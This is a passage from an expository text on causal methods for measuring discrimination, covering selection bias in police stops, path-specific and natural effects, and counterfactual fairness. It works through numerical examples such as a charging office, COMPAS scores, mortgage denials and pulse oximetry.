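An estimate can be useful even when the biases only roughly cancel, so the charge of coincidence is too strict in one respect. Suppose half of encounters look suspicious to the officer. If being Black doubles the chance of a stop from 10% to 20% in ordinary encounters and from 40% to 80% in suspicious ones, then 80% of stops are suspicious in both groups. Selection causes no bias, even though officers discriminate heavily in whom they stop. If Black people were instead stopped in 75% of suspicious encounters, and force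 were 40 percentage points more likely in suspicious stops than in ordinary ones, the bias would be only about 0.4 points. But the analyst could not tell from the stop records whether the biases nearly cancel, and in the earlier example the raw gap missed the direct effect by 24 points.

### Moving the starting point

The two sides also disagree about how much of the process to measure. Gaebler and colleagues define the total effect as

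TE = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))],

where M(b) and M(w) are the first decision under each perceived race, and Y is the second. The total effect changes perceived race before both decisions, while SATE_M changes it only before the second. In the stop example, the total effect is 8 points for the people officers sight. The direct effect is 10 points for the people officers stop.

They argue that the same quantity can be called a total effect or a second-stage effect, depending on where the decision process begins. Suppose police stop people and arrest some of them, and prosecutors then decide which of those arrested to charge. We might ask how race affects arrest and charging combined, among people the police have stopped. This is a total effect if the process begins with the arrest decision. If the process begins with the decision to stop, it is a second-stage effect, because it applies only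 to people who were stopped.

Changing the name doesn't change what data are needed. An auditor who wants the combined effect still needs information about people whom police stopped but did not arrest, not just files on arrestees.

Measuring a total effect doesn't remove all earlier discrimination. For example, officers may have been patrolling a street because of who lives there. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even birth isn't an obvious place to start, because the race of a child's parents may already have shaped the child's circumstances.

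Choosing whom to include can also change the result. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) studies force in New York among encounters with "potentially stoppable" civilians, which leaves out encounters that could not have led to a stop. In the example, dropping the 50 never-stop encounters from each group raises the chances of force to 36% and 20%, so the effect grows from 8 percentage points to 16, while the causal risk ratio stays at 1.8.

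A police chief should choose a starting point based on what the chief can change. If officers in the example no longer made anti-minority stops, the gap in force per encounter would fall from 8 points to 2. If they kept making those stops but used force on Black civilians at the rates for white civilians, the gap would fall to 3. An audit that measured only the direct effect among stops would find 10 points both before and after the first reform.

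Measuring the effect per encounter requires better data on the people officers leave alone. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) agrees with Knox and colleagues that the total effect can be calculated if the analyst knows how many encounters police had with each group, though unrecorded differences between the encounters could still distort the result. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using data on people's movements, known as mobility data, in studies of New York.

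Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras, which record passing cars whether or not police stop them. Researchers could link number plates to police records and compare how often officers search, ticket or use force on similar drivers of different races. Shootings would probably be too rare to study this way. The cameras also wouldn't isolate the direct effect of race on force after a stop, because they can't record how suspicious or threatened the officer felt.

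## Choosing which causal paths count as unfair

Even after an analyst has decided where the process begins, race may affect the decision through several causal paths, and people may accept some of them and object to others. Path-specific methods measure the effect of race along only the chosen paths.

### Controlled and natural effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the quantities that most of these methods use. Let Y(b, r) be the decision about an arrestee who is Black and has record r, and let R(b) and R(w) be the records the same person would have had as a Black or a white person. Then:

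- Controlled direct effect at r = E[Y(b, r) − Y(w, r)]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(b, R(w)) − Y(w, R(w))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(w, R(b)) − Y(w, R(w))]

The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing race when everyone has the same record. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing only how prosecutors respond to race, while each person keeps the record they would have had if white. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing each person's record from the one they would have had if white to the one they would have had if Black, while prosecutors respond to everyone as white.

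Pearl uses the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin to show how the two direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The drug has a controlled direct effect if we make the patient take aspirin either way. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables constant never disables the direct path.

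If the rates in the charging table reflect real effects, the controlled direct effect is 5 points with or without a record, so the natural direct effect is also 5 points. The natural indirect effect is 9 points, since white arrestees with the records of Black arrestees would face charges 48% of the time instead of 39%. In Pearl's hiring example, the indirect effect is the preference for one sex that would remain if employers could not find out an applicant's sex.

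Defining R(b) and R(w) requires imagining a change to a person's race before the record arose, so the constructivist objections are stronger here than in a study of prosecutors alone.

### From paths to a number

Pearl extended the idea to any set of paths by switching paths off. Each variable still responds to race along the paths left on, but along the others it responds as if the person belonged to the reference group. Prosecutors charge Black arrestees 53% of the time, and for this group the method gives three answers.

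| Paths counted as unfair | Charging rate with those paths off | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 48% | 5 points |
| Direct and policing paths | 42% | 11 points |
| All paths | 39% | 14 points |

In the middle row, policing is equal, so 40% of Black arrestees have a record. Prosecutors charge Black arrestees at the rates for white arrestees, which are 30% without a record and 60% with one, so 42% are charged overall (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%).

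These numbers are simple because a record raises the chance of a charge by 30 points for both races. Suppose prosecutors charge 75% of Black arrestees who have a record, up from 65%. The raw gap grows to 20 points, and the direct effect now depends on which race's share of arrestees with records we use to average it.

| | White arrestees' records | Black arrestees' records |
|---|---|---|
| Share without a record (difference of 5 points) | 70% | 40% |
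| Share with a record (difference of 15 points) | 30% | 60% |
| Direct effect | 8 points | 11 points |
| Rest of the gap | 12 points | 9 points |

Both columns are correct. Three of the 20 points arise only because Black arrestees have more records and are also treated more harshly for having one, so those points depend on both the direct and indirect routes. Pearl's theorem accounts for them by reversing one comparison. The total effect of changing race from white to Black equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, or 9 − (−11) = 20.

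If the office hid race from prosecutors, the gap would be 9 points if they then treated everyone as they now treat white arrestees, and 12 points if they treated everyone as they now treat Black arrestees. A report that gives a single direct effect without naming the reference group omits this difference.

### Labelling variables instead of paths

Judging every path separately is a lot of work, so Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead. In their account, a sceptic objects to every path from race to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that race influences in a way people accept. Someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, which is a variable, such as a name, that is closely correlated with race and should not affect the decision.

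If the prior record is a resolving variable, the sceptic counts only the 5 points. To count 11 points, the sceptic has to add past offences to the causal graph as a separate variable and label them, rather than the record, as resolving. The benevolent analyst counts 11 points by labelling both the race stated in the file and heavier policing as proxies. The two positions differ most over paths nobody has thought about, which the sceptic counts as discrimination and the benevolent analyst excuses.

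Removing a proxy from a score's inputs may not remove its influence. Suppose living in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood adds two recorded offences to a person's file, and a score counts recorded offences. If the score leaves out neighbourhood, it still counts the two extra offences. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep neighbourhood as an input and subtract two offences for people who live in the heavily patrolled one. To do this, the analyst needs the causal effect of the neighbourhood, not the observed difference between neighbourhoods, because race may also affect records in other ways.

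In *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths, then choose the model that fits the data best while keeping that effect within set limits. They also suggest representing affirmative action as a minimum effect along paths that people consider valid, such as academic merit. Silvia Chiappa applies path-specific effects to decisions about individuals, asking whether the decision about a person would have been the same if their race had been different along the unfair paths only.

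*PC-Fairness* (2019) shows that many causal definitions differ in just two choices: which paths count, and how much we take as given about the people. The total effect counts all paths and averages over everyone. Counterfactual fairness also counts all paths, but averages only over people with the same race and observed characteristics.

### Splitting a raw gap into three parts

Some of a raw gap may not be an effect of race at all. Zhang and Bareinboim proposed a formula, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sets out, that divides the whole gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Spurious differences come from factors that vary with race but that race does not cause. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, and with Black arrestees as the people of interest, the formula is:

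- Direct part = E[Y(b) | Black] − E[Y(w, R(b)) | Black]
- Indirect part = E[Y(w, R(b)) | Black] − E[Y(w) | Black]
- Spurious part = E[Y(w) | Black] − E[Y(w) | white]

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the raw gap. In the original charging example, the parts are 53 − 48 = 5, 48 − 39 = 9 and 39 − 39 = 0.

An analyst might instead assume that the record varies with race only because of a shared history, and so draw no arrow from race to the record in the causal diagram. Changing a Black arrestee's race to white would then leave the record unchanged, so E[Y(w) | Black] would be 48%. The direct part would still be 5 points, but the other 9 points would count as spurious instead of indirect.

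A "spurious" effect may still be unjust, because the term describes only where the effect arises. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that spurious effects arise before race in the causal graph instead of after it. The indirect part does not by itself establish unfairness either, because *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that it still mixes fair and unfair influences. The 9 points, for example, combine heavier policing with other offences.

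### What the data must satisfy

The natural effects depend on Y(b, R(w)), the decision about a Black arrestee who has the record they would have had if white. This outcome combines two conditions that never occur together. Nobody can observe it, even in a randomized trial, as Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, a paper about the harms of treatments.

Analysts estimate the average anyway by making three assumptions about people who are alike on recorded background facts:

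- Race is unrelated to the records they would have and the decisions they would face under each race.
- Among people of the same race, the actual record is unrelated to the potential decisions.
- The data contain people of both races with every relevant kind of record.

If there are no background facts to adjust for, the natural effects then follow from the charging table:

Natural direct effect = Σᵣ [E(Y | b, r) − E(Y | w, r)] × Pr(r | w)

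Natural indirect effect = Σᵣ E(Y | w, r) × [Pr(r | b) − Pr(r | w)]

The second assumption is often the hardest to defend. It fails if the analyst overlooks a confounder, such as the district in the earlier example of police witnesses. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* that the controlled direct effect requires weaker assumptions. Analysts can estimate it even when race affects a factor that influences both the record and the decision, as long as they measure that factor and use a suitable estimator.

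Some path-specific effects cannot be measured even with the right graph and no hidden causes. Pearl gave an example of this problem, which later writers named the recanting witness. Suppose that in another office, race affects where people live, and heavy patrols affect charging both by giving more residents a record and by supplying more police witnesses. An auditor objects to the first path and accepts the second. To measure the first path alone, the auditor has to imagine someone whose record reflects the district where they would live if Black, while the police witnesses reflect the district where they would live if white. The district must take two values for the same person, which is why the problem is named after a witness who changes their account.

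Suppose 60% of Black and 30% of white arrestees live in heavily patrolled districts. In those districts 60% of arrestees have a record, compared with 20% elsewhere. Prosecutors charge 70% of arrestees from heavily patrolled districts, with or without a record. Elsewhere they charge 70% of those with a record and 20% of those without. Overall, they charge 54% of Black arrestees and 42% of white arrestees.

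How much of the 12-point gap comes through records depends on where each person would live as a white person and as a Black person. If everyone who would live in a heavily patrolled district as a white person would also live in one as a Black person, then 30% of people would live in one only as a Black person. Their higher chance of a record raises their charging rate by 20 points, so the effect through records is 6 points (0.30 × 20). If instead nobody would live in a heavily patrolled district in both cases, then 60% of people would live in one only as a Black person, and the effect is 12 points (0.60 × 20).

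The second world is far-fetched, but the data would be identical in both, and worlds in between would give other answers. Even an experiment that assigned race, district and record would not help, because it would show each person under only one race. The auditor could assume the first world, or count both routes out of the district together, which gives 12 points in both worlds. The 11-point figure in the main example does not have this problem as long as heavier policing affects charges only through the record.

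### COMPAS scores

Several teams have applied these methods to the COMPAS data from Broward County. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) treats age and sex as factors that vary with race without being caused by it. It estimates that white defendants' risk is 2.6 points (± 0.4) lower than it would be if they had the same mix of ages and sexes as all defendants. Age accounts for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4.

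The assumption that race doesn't cause age is less safe among defendants than it seems to be in the general population, because police decide whom to arrest. If officers stop young Black men for things they overlook in young white men, the ages of Black defendants partly reflect discrimination, and the graph's "spurious" category includes that discrimination.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) trained a new predictor on the same data and found that race had a negligible direct effect on its predictions. Removing the indirect effect reduced the racial gap by 5%, and removing the spurious effect reduced it by 3%. Plečko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of about 6 points in the company's own predictions. The two findings are compatible because a new model trained to predict reoffending need not reproduce whatever caused that effect.

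*Mind the Gap* (2024) considers a hypothetical court that has accepted the indirect and spurious effects as business necessities. The indirect effect was smaller in the company's predictions than in actual reoffending, which raised no concern. But converting risks into yes-or-no predictions added to the racial gap through both effects, and the court had not said whether that was acceptable.

This addition can be large, as in the charging office example. The earlier score, which is 30% for arrestees without a record and 60% for those with one, averages 9 points higher for Black arrestees than for white arrestees. If the office flags everyone who scores above 50%, it flags 60% of Black arrestees and 30% of white arrestees. The gap grows from 9 points to 30, and all of it runs through the record. Permitting a path therefore doesn't settle how much difference an office may create along it.

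### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) studied 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

The study uses interventional effects, a variation on Pearl's natural effects. It draws finances at random from those of white or Black applicants in similar neighbourhoods and compares the expected denial rates. This replaces the question of what finances a particular applicant would have had as a member of another race. In a sample of 30,000 applications, the estimated total effect of race was 7.9 points.

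| Route from race to denial | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through the applicant's finances | 6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 |

About 77% of the effect was therefore indirect. Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 points to debt relative to income, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to loan size relative to property value. If these figures are right, ending direct discrimination by lenders would leave about three quarters of the gap.

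The exact split is doubtful. Rajamanickam presents the method as allowing for hidden factors that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but the proof doesn't support this. One step equates the denial rate among people who have certain finances with the rate we would see if we gave people those finances. The two rates could differ if, for example, wealthy parents help some applicants save for a deposit and also guarantee their loans. In that case, the 1.9 points would not be the lower bound on direct discrimination that Rajamanickam describes.

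The credit scores are also a problem because Rajamanickam had to infer them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for denied ones. The inferred scores therefore depend partly on the decision they are supposed to help explain, which could distort the direct effect in either direction. The direct effect is also fragile by the study's own test, since a hidden factor associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 could account for all of it.

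Treating a neighbourhood's income and racial make-up as background facts, as the study does, is also a choice. Rajamanickam acknowledges that segregation may make them consequences of race, and expects reclassifying them to increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one.

*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) found the opposite pattern in one of its experiments on US mortgage data. The overall gap was 4 points, the direct effect was 5.5 points, and the indirect and spurious effects were negligible. The two studies used different data and methods, so both could be right about their own cases. Together they offer little support for a general claim about how much lending discrimination is direct.

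### Oxygen readings in critical care

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this error affects the use of mechanical ventilation. They studied 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV).

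They separated the oxygen measurements from other data recorded after admission, such as laboratory results and vital signs. Their estimand compares Black patients' expected treatment with the treatment expected if only their oxygen measurements had been generated as they would be for a white patient. The other data, and the way doctors respond to race, stay as they would be for a Black patient.

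| Effect of being Black, through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The effect on who received ventilation was very small, but Black patients spent longer on it. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an indirect effect without the laboratory results and vital signs, as some earlier work had done, and found that leaving them out could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

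The hours measure the harm from faulty devices imperfectly. The oxygen measurements include the oximeter's reading, the accurate reading from an arterial blood test, and the difference between them, so real differences in patients' blood oxygen contribute to the effect. The study also includes only patients who had both kinds of reading. It would miss patients whose doctors did not order a blood test because of a falsely reassuring oximeter reading, and these patients may be among those the device harms most.

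Zhang and colleagues warn that the method fails if the oxygen measurements and the other mediators share a hidden cause. The severity of lung disease seems an obvious candidate, since it could affect both blood oxygen and breathing rate. They adjust for measures of health before intensive care, but these may not fully capture how severe the disease is. The confidence intervals, as narrow as 2.2 to 2.5 hours for the larger database, account only for chance variation, not for this risk.

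### Who classifies the paths?

None of these methods can determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice "a domain-specific issue", and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves it to ethical standards and context. A lender and a rejected applicant could agree on every estimate in the New York study and still disagree about whether the disparity is 1.9 or 7.9 points, because they consider different paths unfair.

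Defenders can reply that analysts using other methods make the same choice less openly, for example when they choose the controls for a regression. With path-specific effects, the analyst can report the 5, 11 and 14 points side by side and let the prosecutor, the court or the public argue about which one matters.

Judging each path works well with three paths. With ten there are 1,024 possible sets, and Kilbertus and colleagues admit that the process is "tedious in practice". Labelling variables instead reduces the work, but a single label can hide a disagreement, as when a prior record reflects both heavier policing and other offences.

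### Is the path approach too permissive?

In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) think that counting only some causal paths as unfair can excuse too much. They imagine trials in which low income counts as evidence of guilt. If members of one race earn less because employers discriminate, we can object to the path from race to income. But suppose they earn less because their culture places less value on competing for money. The path then seems unobjectionable, but an innocent member of that group still runs a higher risk of conviction.

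This is a good argument against one way of classifying paths, but not against measuring them. Someone who defends measuring paths can still call the path through income unfair because income is a bad reason to convict anyone, regardless of how the difference in incomes arose.

Di Bello and colleagues propose a different test. Race may affect a verdict by affecting whether the person committed the crime, but the remaining influences of race must add up to zero. For innocent defendants, this means

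Pr(convict | do(Black), do(innocent)) = Pr(convict | do(white), do(innocent)),

where "do" means setting a variable to a value instead of observing it. This allows race to influence the verdict through evidence that the crime itself produced, such as bullet casings, but not through predictors such as income.

The difference between the two sides of this equation is a controlled direct effect in Pearl's sense, with guilt held fixed. So the proposal is closer to the path approach than the criticism suggests. It amounts to a strict general rule for classifying paths. If we applied it to the charging office, every path through the prior record would count as unfair, including the 3 points from offences that equal policing would also have recorded, because the present crime did not produce the old record. But the authors limit their argument to trials, and an auditor would rarely know which arrestees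 were innocent.

Their test also lets influences of race offset each other. Suppose segregation means that witnesses more often see innocent Black people near crime scenes. Di Bello and colleagues would let the court give such testimony less weight against Black defendants, so that the two influences cancel out. A rule that forbids each unfair path separately would prohibit this correction. Path methods don't have to forbid each path separately, though. Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure for proxies, for example, relies on the same kind of cancellation.

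When effects along different pathways cancel out, they can conceal harm as well as correct it. Yan and colleagues describe a population in which a treatment harms half of the people directly and helps them indirectly, and does the reverse for the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, so an auditor who checks only the total effect would miss both harms, including one that might be easy to prevent.

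### When the graph is in doubt

All of these estimates depend on a causal graph, and different methods can produce different graphs from the same data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three algorithms that infer causal graphs to one dataset on US incomes. One found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. Another found the direct path from sex but no path from race to salary. The third could confirm only a path from marital status to salary and left the roles of race and sex unresolved.

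Zanna and colleagues argue that an analyst who ran only the second algorithm could report that the method found no path from race to income among the recorded variables, but not that race has no effect on income. They still support using causal analysis, with its qualifications stated. They propose a standard document that records the assumptions behind a fairness claim, whether the claim holds under other plausible causal graphs, and what an institution decided to do about it. They also distinguish factual uncertainty, which better data may reduce, from disagreement over whether a path is legitimate.

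Disagreement among algorithms is somewhat less damaging than it looks, because analysts can use background knowledge to settle some of it. For example, a charge this week cannot have caused a conviction ten years ago, so the direction of that arrow is already known. Analysts can also split a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts without a full graph, by sorting the other relevant variables into mediators and confounders. Maasch and colleagues call this scheme the Standard Fairness Model. It removes many disputes about arrows between variables such as income and debt, but analysts must still decide whether a neighbourhood is a consequence of race.

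Another response is to report a range. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects when there may be hidden confounders. The charging office could also report limits when it cannot observe how much of the 30-point difference in records comes from heavier policing. If an auditor counts the direct and policing paths as unfair but doesn't know policing's share of that difference, the disparity lies between 5 and 14 points. If the auditor learned from patrol logs that policing explains between 15 and 25 of the 30 points, the range would narrow to between 9.5 and 12.5.

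## Asking whether one person would have been treated differently

The 5, 11 and 14 points in the charging example are averages over many arrestees. An arrestee facing a charge may want to know whether the prosecutor would have charged them if they had been white.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a requirement for predictions. Let Ŷ(b) and Ŷ(w) be the predictions a person would receive as a Black person and as a white person. For a Black person with recorded facts x, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

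P(Ŷ(b) = y | Black, x) = P(Ŷ(w) = y | Black, x) for every possible prediction y,

and the same must hold for white people. A change of race brings all its consequences with it, so the person might have had a different record. (Kusner and colleagues also describe a version that exempts causal paths people accept.)

Both probabilities describe people who really are Black and have the facts x. Kusner and colleagues wanted more than an average effect of zero, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average.

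### Infer, change, recompute

Kusner and colleagues use three steps from Pearl's work on causal models to work out what would have happened to a person. Suppose the person is a Black arrestee with a prior record, a group that prosecutors charge 65% of the time. Suppose also that whether someone has a record depends only on their race and a hidden factor, measured from 0 to 100, that would be the same whatever their race. Black people above 40 and white people above 70 have a record, which gives the 60% and 30% in the original table.

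1. Infer the person's unobserved background factors. This arrestee is Black and has a record, so their place on the scale is somewhere between 40 and 100.
2. Change the person's race in the model. The cutoff for having a record moves from 40 to 70.
3. Recompute everything that follows from race. Half of the range from 40 to 100 is above 70, so the arrestee would have had a 50% chance of a record as a white person. Prosecutors would then charge them 45% of the time (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30%).

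If the rates in the table reflect real effects, being Black raised this arrestee's chance of a charge by 20 percentage points.

A designer can build a fair score from anything that race does not affect, including the hidden factor. The office can't see an arrestee's exact place on the scale, but it could use the middle of the possible range as an estimate.

| Estimated place on the scale | No prior record | Prior record | Average |
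|---|---|---|---|
| White arrestees | 35 | 85 | 50 |
| Black arrestees | 20 | 70 | 50 |

Among arrestees with equal records, Black arrestees now score 15 points lower. Kusner and colleagues intend this kind of correction. They imagine an insurer that uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model that uses only colour will overcharge that group, while a model that also uses race can correct the error.

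The estimates are still not perfectly fair, because the Black arrestee who scores 70 would have scored either 85 or 35 as a white person, depending on the record.

### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. They believed that race and sex had affected all the grades and scores, so they could not use any of these directly.

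"Counterfactual Fairness" presents two fair predictors of law school grades. The first assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects earlier grades, exam scores and law school grades, and is unrelated to race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that estimate. The second calculates how far a student's earlier grades and exam score are above or below what race and sex would predict, and uses only those differences.

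| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All variables | 0.873 |
| All variables except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences from expected grades and scores | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5 to 6% larger than those of the model that used every input. To test the two ordinary models, the researchers assumed their account of knowledge was true and simulated the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on grades or scores in that account.

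A test like this depends on a causal model that the researchers supply. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) reran both fair predictors and compared how they ranked 40 Black men. The two rankings were very different, although each predictor is counterfactually fair according to its own causal model.

Kusner and colleagues also studied 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. They estimated that arrests would have fallen from 5,659 to 3,722 if every man had been white. Their model assumed that a hidden factor called "criminality" was unrelated to race among the men police stopped. This assumption would be false if police stopped Black men on weaker grounds, the problem Knox and colleagues raised about stop records. Kusner and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and don't claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

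### Why data cannot settle one person's case

The 20-point answer for the Black arrestee depends on assuming that people would keep the same place on the hidden scale. Suppose instead that whether someone would have a record as a Black person is unrelated to whether they would have one as a white person. Then, whatever their actual record, the arrestee's chance of having one as a white person is 30%, the same as for white arrestees in general. Prosecutors would charge them 39% of the time if they were white, and the difference is 26 points.

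At the other extreme, nobody would have a record under both races.

| How the two potential records are related | Chance of a record if white, for a Black arrestee with one | Effect of being Black, with a record | Effect of being Black, without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place on one scale | 50% | 20 points | 5 points |
| Unrelated | 30% | 26 points | −4 points |
| Never a record under both races | 0% | 35 points | −17.5 points |

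All of these fit the charging data equally well, as does every value from 20 to 35 points for an arrestee with a record. The average over all Black arrestees is 14 points in each case (for example, 0.6 × 26 − 0.4 × 4 = 14), so knowing the total effect does not help us choose among them, and neither would an experiment that assigned race at birth.

Background knowledge might settle the question. If being Black can add a record but never prevent one, the answer is 20 points. That assumption is plausible if we consider only police patrols. It is less certain if we consider a whole life, because different schools, neighbours and jobs could lead a person into trouble or keep them out of it.

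Partial identification means reporting the full range of answers that the data and stated assumptions allow. For the arrestee with a record, the range is wide, 20 to 35 points, but all of it is above zero, so race made a charge more likely. For a Black arrestee without a record, the range runs from −17.5 to 5 points, so we don't know whether being white would have helped.

### Bounds for COMPAS

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general way to calculate such ranges. An algorithm searches for causal graphs that fit the data, and the analyst discards any that contradict background knowledge. A second algorithm samples thousands of complete causal models consistent with the remaining graphs and the data, calculates the fairness measure in each, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Hidden factors could take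 any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough, such as 17 for four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. Rho and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS scores, comparing Black defendants with all others and counting scores above 5 as high. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely to have a high score, but the counterfactual effect of race was exactly zero. The method attributed the whole gap to hidden causes of both race and the score, with an interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points for this spurious effect.

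The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so any model consistent with it would give an effect of zero. An analyst who thinks that policing gives Black defendants longer records would add such a path, and could find a large effect in the same data. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another search algorithm might produce a different graph. They also argue that the spurious gap is unfair, because an algorithm could be inferring facts such as a defendant's zip code.

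When the graph did allow an effect, the intervals were wide. For women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and more prior offences, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they depend partly on how often the algorithm samples each of the models that fit the data equally well. In the charging example, an algorithm that rarely sampled models with a single hidden scale could produce an interval that excludes the 20-point answer, even though the data don't contradict it. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the full range.

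### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to statistical parity, also called demographic parity. If it were, auditors could avoid these difficulties, because they can check statistical parity with only predictions and race.

Counterfactual fairness implies parity under common assumptions. If a predictor uses only background factors that race does not affect, and those factors have the same distribution in each group, then the predictions do too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for Berkeley when there is no confounding. This makes the requirement very strict. Berkeley would have failed it even if every department had admitted men and women at equal rates, unless we exempted the choice of department.

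But the implication fails if age varies with race without being an effect of it, because a score based only on age is then counterfactually fair and still differs between groups. In Rho and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS, a counterfactual effect of zero similarly occurs with a 25-point gap. Kusner and colleagues had also pointed out that parity may not hold when an analyst can't calculate the hidden factors exactly. If the charging office flagged everyone with an estimated place above 80, it would flag 30% of white arrestees and no Black arrestees.

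To argue in the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and call its output the hidden factor. By definition, changing race doesn't change the hidden factor, so the predictor passes.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number a hidden factor does not make it a real cause. This matters in the charging office example. Suppose the office flags every white arrestee with a record, and draws lots to flag half of the Black arrestees with one. It flags 30% of each group, so parity holds. But the office always flags a white arrestee with a record, and would flag that same person at most half the time if they were Black. The rule is therefore counterfactually unfair, however the record a person would have if white is related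 to the one they would have if Black.

Silva's example uses a normally distributed measure, such as a test score. The predictor, z, is the number of standard deviations a person scores above or below the average for their race, so it has the same distribution in every group. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores the same person would have under two different races. For people with prediction z, the predictions under the other race would have a mean of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ². The two predictions are certain to match only if ρ = 1. Nobody can estimate ρ, because each person has a score under only one race.

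Rosenblatt and Witter recommend a simple method that takes a person's percentile within their own group and gives them the prediction at the same percentile of the whole population. This would be counterfactually fair if a change of race left everyone's percentile the same. That causal assumption may be reasonable, but data on predictions and race can't confirm it.

Rosenblatt and Witter's result is still useful for checking a causal model, because unequal predictions are evidence against a model that implies parity. On the law school data, they found no sign of group differences in predictions from estimated knowledge, but clear differences in predictions that used the gaps between actual and expected scores. Silva argues that such a result is evidence against the causal model, not against the definition of fairness.

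### When a group criterion is the right test

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that which group fairness criterion matches counterfactual fairness depends on why race and the recorded outcome are associated.

| Reason for the association | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Race affects how the outcome is recorded | Groups commit crimes equally often, but police record more of one group's crimes | Statistical parity |
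| Race and the outcome affect who is in the data | Disease and social status both affect who has a lab test | Equal error rates |
| Race and the predictors affect who is in the data | Race and finances both affect who uses a particular bank | Calibration |

In the COMPAS dispute, if the difference in base rates came only from unequal policing, neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive parity would be the right test of counterfactual fairness.

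Anthis and Veitch also show that fairness need not reduce accuracy if the data are biased. They took US income data, simulated a protected group, and made the outcome affect who stayed in the data. A counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the original data (86.6% against 85.7%).

These results assume that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that within each racial group, the data predict the outcome only through features that race does not affect. This assumption fails for the charging office, because race affects the record and the record affects the charge.

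Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, as the effects in the lottery do. But a designer who adjusts a predictor until it satisfies parity deliberately makes effects cancel. So checking the matching criterion is a good way to detect unfairness, but enforcing it achieves counterfactual fairness less reliably than Anthis and Veitch suggest.

The question is harder when race affects the real outcome. Silva considers a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score would not count this disadvantage against the owner, but the owner would still face the higher risk. Silva accepts that the loan may not benefit the owner, and suggests that public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks could share the cost of failure, which the lender and the owner would otherwise bear.

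### Does the question make sense?

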